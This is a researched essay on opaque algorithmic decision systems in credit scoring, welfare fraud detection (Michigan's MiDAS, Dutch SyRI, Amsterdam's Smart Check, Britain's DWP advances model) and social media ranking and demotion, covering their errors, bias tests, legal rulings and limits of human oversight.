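In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his limit on the Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs, was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Customer service could not explain the difference. One of Apple's co-founders then reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Credit scoring is usually invisible, but here two people in the same household could compare their results.

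The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) analysed applications from nearly 400,000 New Yorkers and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no unlawful discrimination. Many couples had assumed that shared finances entitled them to equal terms, but the partners' credit histories often differed, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

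That finding does not mean that women and men received equal credit overall. If a woman has a thin credit history because the couple's loans were in her husband's name, her lower limit counts as justified when she is compared with people who have equivalent histories. The regulator acknowledged that lawful scoring can perpetuate past inequality. Even a fair model gives wrong results when the credit file is wrong, and the regulator cited a federal study in which 5% of consumers had errors in their credit reports serious enough to raise their borrowing costs.

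Goldman Sachs could explain to the regulator every decision that people had complained about, but it had not explained those decisions to the customers. The regulator noted that the law required reasons only for a refusal, not for a low credit limit. An applicant the bank refused could therefore learn more about the decision than one it gave a low limit.

Publicity got faster results than the law did, though few customers can attract as much attention as a co-founder of Apple. Within days the bank raised both wives' limits and dropped a rule that made customers wait six months before they could appeal. Apple later explained on its website what data the bank used, and a new programme gave some refused applicants advice on how to qualify. More than 70,000 people had joined it by the time of the report. The bank kept using its model, but the complaints made the model easier to understand and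 its decisions easier to contest.

### Two European rulings

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect a person. Where it allows such decisions, people generally have a right to human review and to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Credit agencies could argue that these rights did not apply to them, because they only supplied a score and the bank made the decision.

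The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. After a lender refused her, a German woman had asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, how it calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, applicants would be unable to learn how their scores were calculated, because the bank would not know and the agency would not have to tell them.

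The second case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The American refusal notice in the example leaves this out. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

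The rulings give Europeans a stronger right to an explanation than Americans have, at least on paper. But Europeans must ask for the explanation and may have to sue to get it, whereas American lenders must respond to every applicant they refuse. The SCHUFA ruling also depends on how heavily the lender relied on the score, which an applicant can rarely prove. The EU's newer AI Act adds duties for credit-scoring systems, although it exempts AI used to detect financial fraud.

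### Rules that governments can withdraw

For nearly 50 years, Regulation B included an "effects test". Under this test, a lender could break the law by using a rule that looked neutral but disadvantaged a protected group, which is known as disparate impact. The lender could defend the rule by proving that it served a legitimate business need, unless a less discriminatory rule would have served the same need. The test mattered especially for credit scoring, because a model that never receives an applicant's sex or race can still produce unequal results, even if nobody intends them.

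The CFPB proposed removing the test in November 2025 and published the final rule in April 2026, effective 21 July. It adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed (Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026)). The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and limits special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The Trump administration had already taken other steps to reduce fair-lending supervision, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

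These changes leave in place the refusal notice, the right to see a score and the ban on intentional discrimination. New York also has its own fair-lending law. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out that courts may still disagree with the CFPB about what the 1974 act means. But the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that the rule destroys the core of the agency's fair-lending enforcement.

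Credit scoring came under substantial oversight even though it stayed hidden. That oversight came from legislation, so it arrived late, and a later government could remove part of it without changing how visible scoring was. Borrowers cannot easily make up for lost oversight themselves. A refused applicant can read the reasons in a notice, but finding out whether a model disadvantages women or black applicants as a group requires comparing thousands of decisions, and usually only the lender and its regulators have the records.

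## Fraud detection: secrecy defended as a need

An American lender must give reasons for refusing a loan, but a bank or benefits office often explains very little when it freezes an account or holds up a payment because a program suspects fraud. The usual defence is that explanations would help criminals.

### How a fraud model flags people

A fraud model works much like a credit scorecard, but instead of old loans, its builders use past card payments that customers disputed or benefit claims that investigators checked. The score is often an estimated probability of fraud. The operator chooses a threshold, and a case that scores above it gets extra attention, such as a text message to the cardholder, a blocked payment or a visit from an investigator.

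Fraud is usually rare, so even an accurate model can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a benefits agency receives 100,000 claims and 1% of them are fraudulent. Its model detects 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

- Of the 1,000 fraudulent claims, the model flags 900.
- Of the 99,000 honest claims, it flags 4,950.

The agency now has 5,850 flagged claims, of which 4,950 (about 85%) are honest. The next table uses the same model and changes only the fraud rate.

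| Share of claims that are fraudulent | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Honest share of all flagged claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 85% |
| 3% | 2,700 | 4,850 | 64% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 33% |
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 5% |

The last row matters because developers often train and test a model on past investigations, where wrongdoing is far more common than among ordinary applicants. A model can perform very well on those files, but once it is in use, most of the people it flags may be honest.

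A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more fraud. If raising the threshold cut detection to 60% and false alarms to 0.5%, the agency in the first row would flag 600 fraudulent claims and 495 honest ones, and it would miss the other 400 fraudulent claims.

The flags are wrong 85% of the time, but they still help investigators find fraud, because 15% of flagged claims are fraudulent, compared with 1% of claims chosen at random. A flag therefore justifies looking at a claim again, though it is very weak grounds for accusing the claimant.

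### What secrecy protects

Defenders of secrecy argue that fraudsters adapt. If a bank reviews every card payment above $500, thieves who find out will spend $499. The same applies to a model's weights, because someone who knows which answers raise the score can change those answers.

This argument is strong for some kinds of information and weak for others.

| Information | What a fraudster gains from it | What other people gain from it |
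|---|---|---|
| Exact thresholds and weights | A way to stay just below the threshold | Experts can test the model |
| Characteristics the model uses | Some help, if they are easy to fake | People can object to unfair ones |
| Share of fraud it detects | Encouragement, if the share is low | The public can judge whether it is worth the money |
| Share of its flags that are wrong | Almost nothing | Staff, judges and claimants learn how much a flag is worth |
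| Its existence and purpose | Very little, since fraudsters expect checks | Anyone can ask questions about it |

Even for thresholds, secrecy protects less than it seems to. A gang that submits hundreds of claims can vary them and see which get through, while an honest person who makes one claim learns nothing from a delay. Operators can also check some cases at random, and fraudsters cannot avoid those checks by knowing the rules.

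Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the country's benefits, used the same argument to withhold fairness results. It had tested whether one of its fraud models treated groups differently, but said that publishing the results would help fraudsters (Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*). Public Law Project, a legal charity, then obtained an 11-page analysis through a freedom of information request (Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*). After criticism from a parliamentary committee, the department promised to publish such analysis itself (Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*), and it did so in July 2025. Five months later it still described the model as effective, although its performance figures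 dated from before the publication.

### Michigan's automatic accusations

In 2013 Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to process unemployment benefits. State officials said it saved money, streamlined claims and rooted out fraud, according to Michigan Public (2015). Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a non-profit for unemployed workers, told the station that MiDAS had replaced human adjudicators.

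MiDAS both flagged suspicious claims and decided fraud cases. Government Technology reports that it decided them with no human backup from October 2013 to August 2015, including some cases dating back to 2007. Bridge Michigan adds that the state later acknowledged this failure and the automatic fines that made it worse.

Reports of the case give several totals, which count different things.

- The system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).
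- The agency has acknowledged that MiDAS falsely accused about 20,000 people while it worked without human backup.
- About 28,000 further fraud findings had some human involvement. Their error rate was lower but still significant.
- The agency's initial estimate of the number of people affected was upwards of 40,000, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

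The best-known figure, an error rate of 93%, comes from a state review published in December 2016. It applies to the cases that the computer decided, not to all 53,633 (Associated Press, 2017). If MiDAS falsely accused 20,000 people at that rate, it decided about 21,500 cases by itself.

A separate figure supports this. Michigan's auditor general found that only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed were upheld, according to Michigan Public (2016). Innocent people are more likely to appeal, so this alone would not prove a 92% error rate across all findings. People had 30 days to contest a finding, but many missed the deadline because nobody had notified them. The state could then take up to four times the disputed sum from their wages or tax refunds, so an accusation over $3,000 could cost someone $12,000.

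The fault came to light slowly. In April 2014 an administrative law judge, Winston Wheaton, attributed one fraud finding to a "glitch" in the new system, and other judges hearing appeals also mentioned the problem. In 2015 claimants' advocates and local reporters collected more cases, and some of the accused sued. That autumn the agency said employees would start double-checking the computer's findings (FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency’s alleged shortcomings* (2016)). Regularly publishing how often judges overturned the agency's fraud findings could have made the problem public in 2014 without revealing any detection rules.

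Compensation took much longer. The state announced a $20 million settlement in October 2022 (Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022)), and a court gave final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024)). About 3,000 people shared it, an average of under $7,000 each before legal fees (Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024)). The judge congratulated their lawyers on recovering everything for the people they could represent, given limits the state's Supreme Court had set.

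Gray, who had helped expose the system, ran the agency from 2019. Even so, the state was still using MiDAS when it awarded Deloitte, a consultancy, a $78 million contract to replace it (Bridge Michigan).

### Two Dutch failures

A Dutch law allowed the government to combine records such as those on work, taxes, debts, housing and benefits, and to search them for people likely to commit fraud. Authorities used the system, called System Risk Indication (SyRI), in particular neighbourhoods, often poor ones. Civil-rights groups and a trade union federation sued the state.

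The state refused to disclose SyRI's risk model and indicators, using the standard argument that people might adjust their behaviour. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but ruled that the law breached the right to respect for private life. Nobody outside the government could check how SyRI reached its results, and the law did not require officials to tell people that it had marked them as a risk. Without the model, the court itself could not verify the state's description of the system. The state did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

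The ruling still allowed governments to use fraud models, but it meant that a Dutch government could not keep a system secret and expect a court to assume it was fair.

The childcare benefits scandal did far more damage. For about six years the Dutch authorities wrongly accused parents of defrauding a childcare subsidy scheme, and in 2019 it emerged that the authorities had been using an algorithm to create risk profiles. There were nearly 35,000 victims, most of them migrants or children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes an MIT Technology Review investigation. Some families fell into debt and poverty, and the government resigned in 2021.

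The algorithm was only part of the cause. The tax authority often demanded back a family's entire benefit over a small paperwork mistake, which would have ruined people even if officials had picked the files by hand. But the algorithm helped determine who faced that treatment, and the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority had unlawfully used applicants' nationality to select them.

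### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew this history when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers in the city read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city wanted a model to take over this screening, so that it would investigate fewer people and a larger share of the investigations would be justified. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

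According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model scored applications on 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, but not nationality, gender or age. It was an "explainable boosting machine", which makes each characteristic's contribution to the score easier to see. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

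Amsterdam was also unusually open about its fraud detection model. When Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, requested documents and code, the city complied at once. In other investigations, the newsroom had fought for more than a year to get such material. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and sent them the totals. Officials elsewhere could use the same arrangement to let outsiders check a model without seeing anyone's file.

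The first version was biased against migrants even though it did not use nationality. How biased it was depends on the measure.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of those flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applications that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

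The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the second measure and harder on non-Dutch applicants by the others. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications in this data deserved investigation, compared with 60% of the non-Dutch ones. An imperfect model cannot treat both groups equally on every measure when these rates differ. Amsterdam chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

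The data came from past investigations, so part of the difference may reflect whom officials had chosen to investigate and how they had judged them. To correct the bias, the team retrained the model. They increased the weight of problem applications from people with Western nationalities and reduced the weight of those from people with non-Western nationalities. They did the reverse for sound applications. In tests, the difference almost disappeared.

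The bias reversed when the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, in a pilot that Lighthouse Reports dates to June to August 2023. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding problem cases. A higher threshold might have fixed the excess flags, since more than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants. The reversal of the bias was harder to explain. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending about €500,000 plus €35,000 for consultants.

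Because the city was open about the experiment, welfare recipients could influence it, but they could not stop it. A council that represented them got the city to drop some characteristics, including age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to end the experiment, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and scoring everyone was disproportionate. The city continued the experiment for another 20 months.

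### Was Amsterdam punished for being open?

Britain's Universal Credit Advances model is a useful comparison. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people on low incomes, and new claimants can request an advance while they wait for their first payment. The model scores these requests and sends risky ones to an employee, who approves or refuses them.

DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that the model was 2.27 times as likely to refer non-UK nationals as UK nationals. Staff then refused advances to both groups at about the same rate, so non-UK nationals were at least 2.27 times as likely to be referred by mistake. Amsterdam chose the same measure for its own model, Smart Check. The first version wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as others, and its builders knew that the city would cancel the project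 if they could not fix that. DWP promised to retrain its model, judged that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination", and kept it running.

The consequences of a flag differ, which partly justifies the different decisions. When staff approve an advance after a referral, it typically arrives one day late, while an investigator could visit an Amsterdam applicant at home. But the contrast between the two governments also fits a wider pattern, in which agencies that do not measure bias have no embarrassing figures to explain. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

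Rutger Groot Wassink, the Amsterdam official who stopped Smart Check, later told the city council that continuing with a biased model would have been hard to justify and that other parties would rightly have criticised it. The tests and the city's openness therefore made the project politically harder to continue. They also helped prevent another scandal, and the model's poor performance was reason enough to drop it.

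Amsterdam was open about the model but has not been comparably open about the process that replaced it. The city went back to caseworkers, although its own tests had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. It promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times.

Secrecy also failed to protect Rotterdam's model, which the city suspended after journalists exposed it. The journalists found that it had ranked people partly on clothing and fluency in Dutch (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*). Any such comparison leaves out systems that nobody has exposed, so openness may be a greater disadvantage to an agency than these cases suggest.

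### What Britain discloses

DWP's entry in the government's public register of algorithms, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, discloses the model's existence, purpose and general method. It withholds the model's design, how often the department uses it and almost everything about its data, citing an exemption in freedom of information law that covers crime prevention. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, says that the model scores almost a million requests a year and that the department went to court to keep details of its data risks secret.

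The main performance figure is that the model finds fraud about 2.9 times as effectively as random selection. A claimant can't tell from this how often a flag is wrong, because that also depends on how common fraud is. If 1% of requests were fraudulent, about 97% of the flags would be mistaken. The department estimates that fraud and error cost between nothing and £60 million of the £800 million it paid in advances in 2024–25, or at most 7.5%. If 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, about 78% of the flags would be mistaken. These percentages are rough because the official estimate measures money lost, not attempts at fraud.

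The model's benefits are smaller than the department's description suggests. The department says the model helped cut fraud on advances by more than half, but its most senior official told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff refused (Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain, visited the department and saw classified information. It reported in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it was satisfied that the model did not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. Closed inspection like this addresses the worry about tipping off fraudsters, but the public has to trust the inspector's conclusion. Leaving out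 nationality also isn't enough, because other characteristics can stand in for it, as Smart Check shows.

Britain had only one such model in use and four in development or testing in October 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). In October 2026 an opposition MP, Ben Spencer, asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. The minister gave none of these figures and replied that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)). Because of the word "directly", this reply does not cover the advances model, which refers requests to staff who decide whether to pay.

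A month later the department was testing a model that picks existing Universal Credit claims for review (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026). As with advances, the department says staff will make every decision.

### Why a human check may not catch the error

Governments often answer criticism of fraud models by promising that a person will decide. Ben Green thinks this promise is mostly empty. His paper *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) examines 41 laws and policy documents that provide for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by computer, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having someone sign off on the result. Fourteen stress that staff may disagree with the computer. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement but do not define it.

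Green's main evidence is that people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. They tend to accept its advice even when other information contradicts it, a habit called automation bias. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but mainly to detain people the algorithm would release, and their overrides are harsher when the defendant is black.

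The size of this problem matters a great deal when most flags are wrong. In the earlier example, 4,950 honest people reach the reviewer. A reviewer who judges each case afresh and errs in 5% of them wrongly refuses about 250 people. One who follows the computer in half of the cases and judges the rest the same way wrongly refuses more than 2,500.

Little of Green's evidence comes from fraud caseworkers, and some of it conflicts with the rest. For example, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Michigan's record is more relevant to fraud detection, and it supports both views. Human involvement there reduced the error rate but left it high.

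To try to prevent automation bias, the British department mixes risky requests with randomly chosen ones and does not tell staff that a model made the referral or what score it gave. The results suggest that staff don't just approve the model's choices. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but staff upheld the older group's referrals only 0.58 times as often. This is better than the empty sign-off that Green describes, although these figures cannot show that the refusals were right.

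Before an agency used an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the algorithm in writing, show evidence that its human reviewers can catch mistakes, and get public approval. Amsterdam met much of the first requirement, but its elected council heard about Smart Check only in the month planned for the pilot and had no vote on it.

### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy, but not AI "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". A bank can therefore have more duties to a customer under the Act when its model lowers their credit score than when its fraud model freezes their account, although the freeze may do more immediate harm. Data protection law still applies to both.

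The exemption does not cover welfare fraud in general. The Act separately lists systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. This would clearly include a model like MiDAS. An authority might argue that a model which only selects claims for checking does not assess anyone. How much the law applies to systems like Smart Check will depend on how far that argument succeeds.

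The secrecy argument can justify withholding detection thresholds from the public, but it is a poor reason to exempt a whole class of systems from duties such as testing and record-keeping, which a company can fulfil without revealing anything to fraudsters.

### Why these systems were out of sight

Efficiency explains most of these systems. Michigan wanted to save money and catch more fraud. The British department had required every Universal Credit claimant to attend an in-person appointment before it paid an advance, and the model let it check fewer people. Neither adopted its system because the public had rejected a chatbot or other visible AI.

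Amsterdam comes closest to displacement, but people there resented snooping by human officials. Until 2007 the city visited the home of every welfare applicant. Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on policy, wanted Smart Check to spare people who did not need checking. As in the early history of credit scoring, a complaint about intrusive officials gave an authority one more reason to use a calculation.

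Most of the backlash against AI came after the harm. Welfare recipients dislike these systems even before they are used, if someone asks them. Amsterdam's council of recipients opposed Smart Check from the start, and a study described in Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found that benefit recipients reject AI in welfare decisions and that a right of appeal hardly changes their minds. But in Michigan and in the childcare scandal, nobody asked the people affected, and they learned of the system when they received a demand for money.

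Once people could object, hidden use often shrank. SyRI ended, Rotterdam suspended its model, and Bodaar now says that Amsterdam will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Michigan kept its system but put staff back into the process. In Britain, pressure from campaigners and MPs has led to more published information about the advances model, though the department has gone on to test a new model.

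## Content ranking: from human editors to unexplained demotion

Social media companies use AI to decide which posts each person sees and in what order. Users can't see how the ranking is calculated, and a company can change the calculation without telling anyone. Public anger has mostly been about things people could see, such as a published experiment, a list chosen by editors or a deleted post.

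### How ranking works

A large platform can't score every post for every user, so its software first picks a few hundred candidates, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the user is to like, share or comment on each one, mainly from how similar people responded to similar posts. A formula multiplies each probability by a weight the company chose and adds up the results. The posts with the highest totals go to the top, after some adjustments, such as stopping one account from filling the screen.

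Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pieced together Facebook's ranking formula in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Facebook at one stage gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. In 2019 it realised that posts that spread widely were much more likely to contain misinformation or other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 times that of a like.

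The next table applies both weights to three posts. The probabilities are invented, and the example ignores every other kind of reaction.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reshare | Score if a reshare counts 30 | Score if a reshare counts 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry political post | 5% | 2% | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| Local news story | 10% | 1% | 0.40 | 0.115 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 0.2% | 0.26 | 0.203 |

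The political post's first score is 0.05 + (30 × 0.02) = 0.65. The lower weight reverses the order, because the photo overtakes the political post once a reshare counts for less than about 8 likes. The reader and the people who wrote the posts have done nothing differently, and none of them could tell from the feed that a weight had changed.

The public knows about Facebook's weights because a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal documents. Comments kept a high weight in 2020, so Narayanan suspects that the correction also backfired by rewarding divisive posts that start arguments, but nobody outside the company can check this.

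### The emotional contagion study

In June 2014 the journal PNAS published an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users who did not know they were taking part. A month later the journal's editor, Inder Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook might not have followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic colleagues wanted to know whether emotions spread through the News Feed, Facebook's main list of posts. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts containing positive words from one group of users and some posts containing negative words from another. Depending on the user, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out whenever the feed loaded, but it stayed on the page of the friend who posted it. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a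 similar share of posts at random. The control groups had to be separate because 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and 22.4% contained a negative one.

Software then counted the emotional words in what the users themselves wrote.

| What Facebook reduced | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive posts | −0.1 percentage points | +0.04 points |
| Negative posts | +0.06 points | −0.07 points |

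People who posted that week averaged about 200 words, so the largest of these effects is about one fewer positive word every five weeks. Counting words is also a crude measure of mood, since "happy" counts as positive even after "not". In a larger effect, people who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words overall, which is useful to know for a company that earns money from activity.

The reaction was far bigger than the effects. Facebook apologised and promised to revise its internal reviews, according to Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*. Critics learned that Cornell University's ethics board had not supervised the study, because Facebook ran it for its own purposes. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects.

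The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and about 30 other ethicists defended the study in *Nature*. They thought the researchers should have sought an ethical review and told participants afterwards, but pointed out that Facebook changes its ranking all the time and this time had measured an effect and published it. They warned that the extreme response could lead to "such research being done in secret or not at all" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Bioethicists Defend Facebook's Controversial Mood Study*).

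Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, calls the underlying mistake the "A/B illusion". People are suspicious of a company that gives a new feed to a random half of its users and compares the two halves, but few object if it gives everyone the new feed without testing it. The untested launch exposes more people to any harm, and nobody learns whether there was any.

Many critics were not making that mistake, because they were not objecting to added risk. According to The Laboratorium (2015), law professor James Grimmelmann's blog, they objected to the manipulation itself as an offence against dignity and autonomy. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* (2014), an analysis of the debate, likewise found that critics questioned the roles the study had assigned to scientists and subjects. People who object to the manipulation itself can also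 condemn Facebook's everyday adjustments once they know about them. Some users had been shocked to discover that the feed was adjusted at all.

Meyer's warning about incentives still holds despite this objection. Publishing embarrassed Facebook, and the company could avoid a repeat by not publishing its next experiment. It is hard to establish whether companies did this. In early 2023 Narayanan knew of only two published studies in which a major platform company examined the effects of its own algorithms, but nobody has shown that companies published more before 2014. Companies did still publish some large experiments. LinkedIn published one in 2022 that had varied which contacts it suggested to users, and it also drew criticism. In 2023 Meta, Facebook's parent company, and outside academics published experiments on feeds during the 2020 US election, this time with participants who had agreed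 to take part.

Even if publication did fall, that would be only half of what the displacement claim predicts. Outsiders would no longer have known about the tests, but AI would not have moved into any new role, because software already ranked the feed and Facebook already tested changes to it.

### Trending Topics

Trending Topics was a short list of popular news subjects in the top right corner of Facebook's home page. Facebook introduced it in 2014 and employed a small team of editors for it, whose work included writing a one-sentence description of each subject.

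In May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo reported claims by former members of this team that their colleagues had suppressed conservative news. Republican members of Congress demanded more transparency, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Facebook changes 'Trending' feature to rely less on human editors*. Facebook said an internal investigation had found no evidence of bias. On 26 August the company automated most of the team's work and dismissed the team. Poynter (2016) reports that the team had 15 people, while Pixel Envy's *Facebook Trending Stories Are Now Guided Programmatically, Obviously* quotes a report of 26 (19 curators and seven copyeditors).

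Facebook's public explanation, *Search FYI*, says that writing descriptions by hand would have made it hard to offer the list in more countries, and that automation was "something we always hoped to do". It also says "we are making these changes sooner given the feedback" from earlier that year, and that staff would now make fewer individual decisions about topics. A company has some interest in presenting a retreat as a plan, so Facebook may be exaggerating its long-standing hope to automate. The statement about timing is more believable because it concedes that the critics had an effect.

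The automated list failed within days. That weekend it promoted a false report that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for secretly supporting Hillary Clinton (*Facebook changes to Trending Topics questioned after blunder*, 2016). Soon afterwards it featured a story from a website that spread a hoax about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Fortune (2016) covers both incidents. The software was not solely to blame, because Facebook had kept some people working on the list to confirm, among other things, that each topic concerned a real news event.

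Because the list was public, outsiders could at least document its mistakes. Washington Post reporters recorded the trending stories every hour and found four more that were indisputably fake in the first three weeks of September. But the lists were personalised, so another user might have seen different topics. Facebook's *Continuing Our Updates to Trending* (2017) announced that everyone in a region would see the same topics, which made the list easier to check.

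Facebook closed Trending in June 2018. *Removing Trending From Facebook* (Hardiman, 2018) says that people had found it less and less useful, that it ran in only five countries and that it supplied under 1.5% of clicks to news publishers. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook kills its Trending Topics feature* (2018) doubts that these were the only reasons, given the trouble the list had caused.

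Of the cases so far, this is the most direct evidence that backlash can lead a company to replace a visible human role with a less visible automated one. The change followed the complaints, and Facebook linked the two. But the complaints sped up a change that Facebook says it already wanted, and it affected at most 26 jobs on a minor feature. The critics were also complaining about people, and Facebook offered automation as a remedy for human bias, much as lenders once offered credit scores, so the episode offers little evidence of what a company does when customers dislike AI.

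The original story came from former editors, who could describe how colleagues chose the news. Outsiders lost this kind of account, and the hourly records could not replace it. Gizmodo's *Facebook's Trending News Is a Total Mess* reports that engineers would now adjust the list, and that about six had been working on its algorithm earlier that year. A reader who notices that a subject is missing from an automated list can't tell whether an engineer's choice kept it out or too few people were discussing it.

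### Demotion instead of deletion

When a platform deletes a post, the author can notice and complain. A platform can also leave the post up and show it to fewer people. This is *demotion*, which users often call shadowbanning. In the earlier example, with a reshare counting 30, halving the political post's score would move it from first place to second, and cutting the score to a third would move it to last.

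Gillespie's *Do Not Recommend* (2022) gives the fullest account of the practice. A platform first needs a program that recognises unwanted posts. YouTube trained one on the judgements of human raters, who had time to search the web and check a video's claims. Facebook seems to reuse the programs that find posts to delete, so a post with a very high score is removed and one with a slightly lower score may be shown to fewer people. The platform can then exclude a post from the candidates for recommendation, lower its rank, or do either for some users only.

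A small demotion can have a large effect. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and reduced the chance that each user would see it. A 10% reduction hardly changed the post's reach, but a 20% reduction cut it to a tenth.

The reason is that sharing compounds. Suppose 100 people see a post at first and each viewer brings in an average of 1.2 new viewers. The audience keeps growing until the post runs out of new people. A 10% cut lowers that average to 1.08, so the audience still grows. A 20% cut lowers it to 0.96, so each round of new viewers is smaller than the last and the post reaches about 2,500 viewers in total. With a 30% cut, the total is about 625.

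Facebook announced its demotion policy in May 2018 and YouTube announced its own in January 2019, each after about two years of criticism for spreading misinformation. YouTube later reported that Americans spent 70% less time watching videos covered by its policy through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to. Outsiders can hardly confirm this, because YouTube also decides which videos the policy covers.

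Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, argued that wherever the company draws the line, posts attract more interest as they get closer to it. Stricter rules would therefore only move the problem, while demotion would remove the reward of extra attention. Gillespie is unconvinced by this theory, and heard less flattering reasons for demotion in informal conversations with platform staff. They said it carries less political risk than removal, because conservative critics protest loudly when their posts disappear. It also lets a company keep earning money from users who seek the material out, and act against posts it considers bad but can't easily define. Gillespie promised not to quote these conversations, so readers have to rely on his account of them.

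Anger at visible removals gives companies a motive to use a quieter method, which fits the displacement claim. But Gillespie offers no measurement showing that removals fell as demotion grew, and platforms went on deleting posts. Many critics had also complained specifically that recommendation systems were promoting conspiracy theories, so YouTube was partly doing what people had asked when it demoted those videos.

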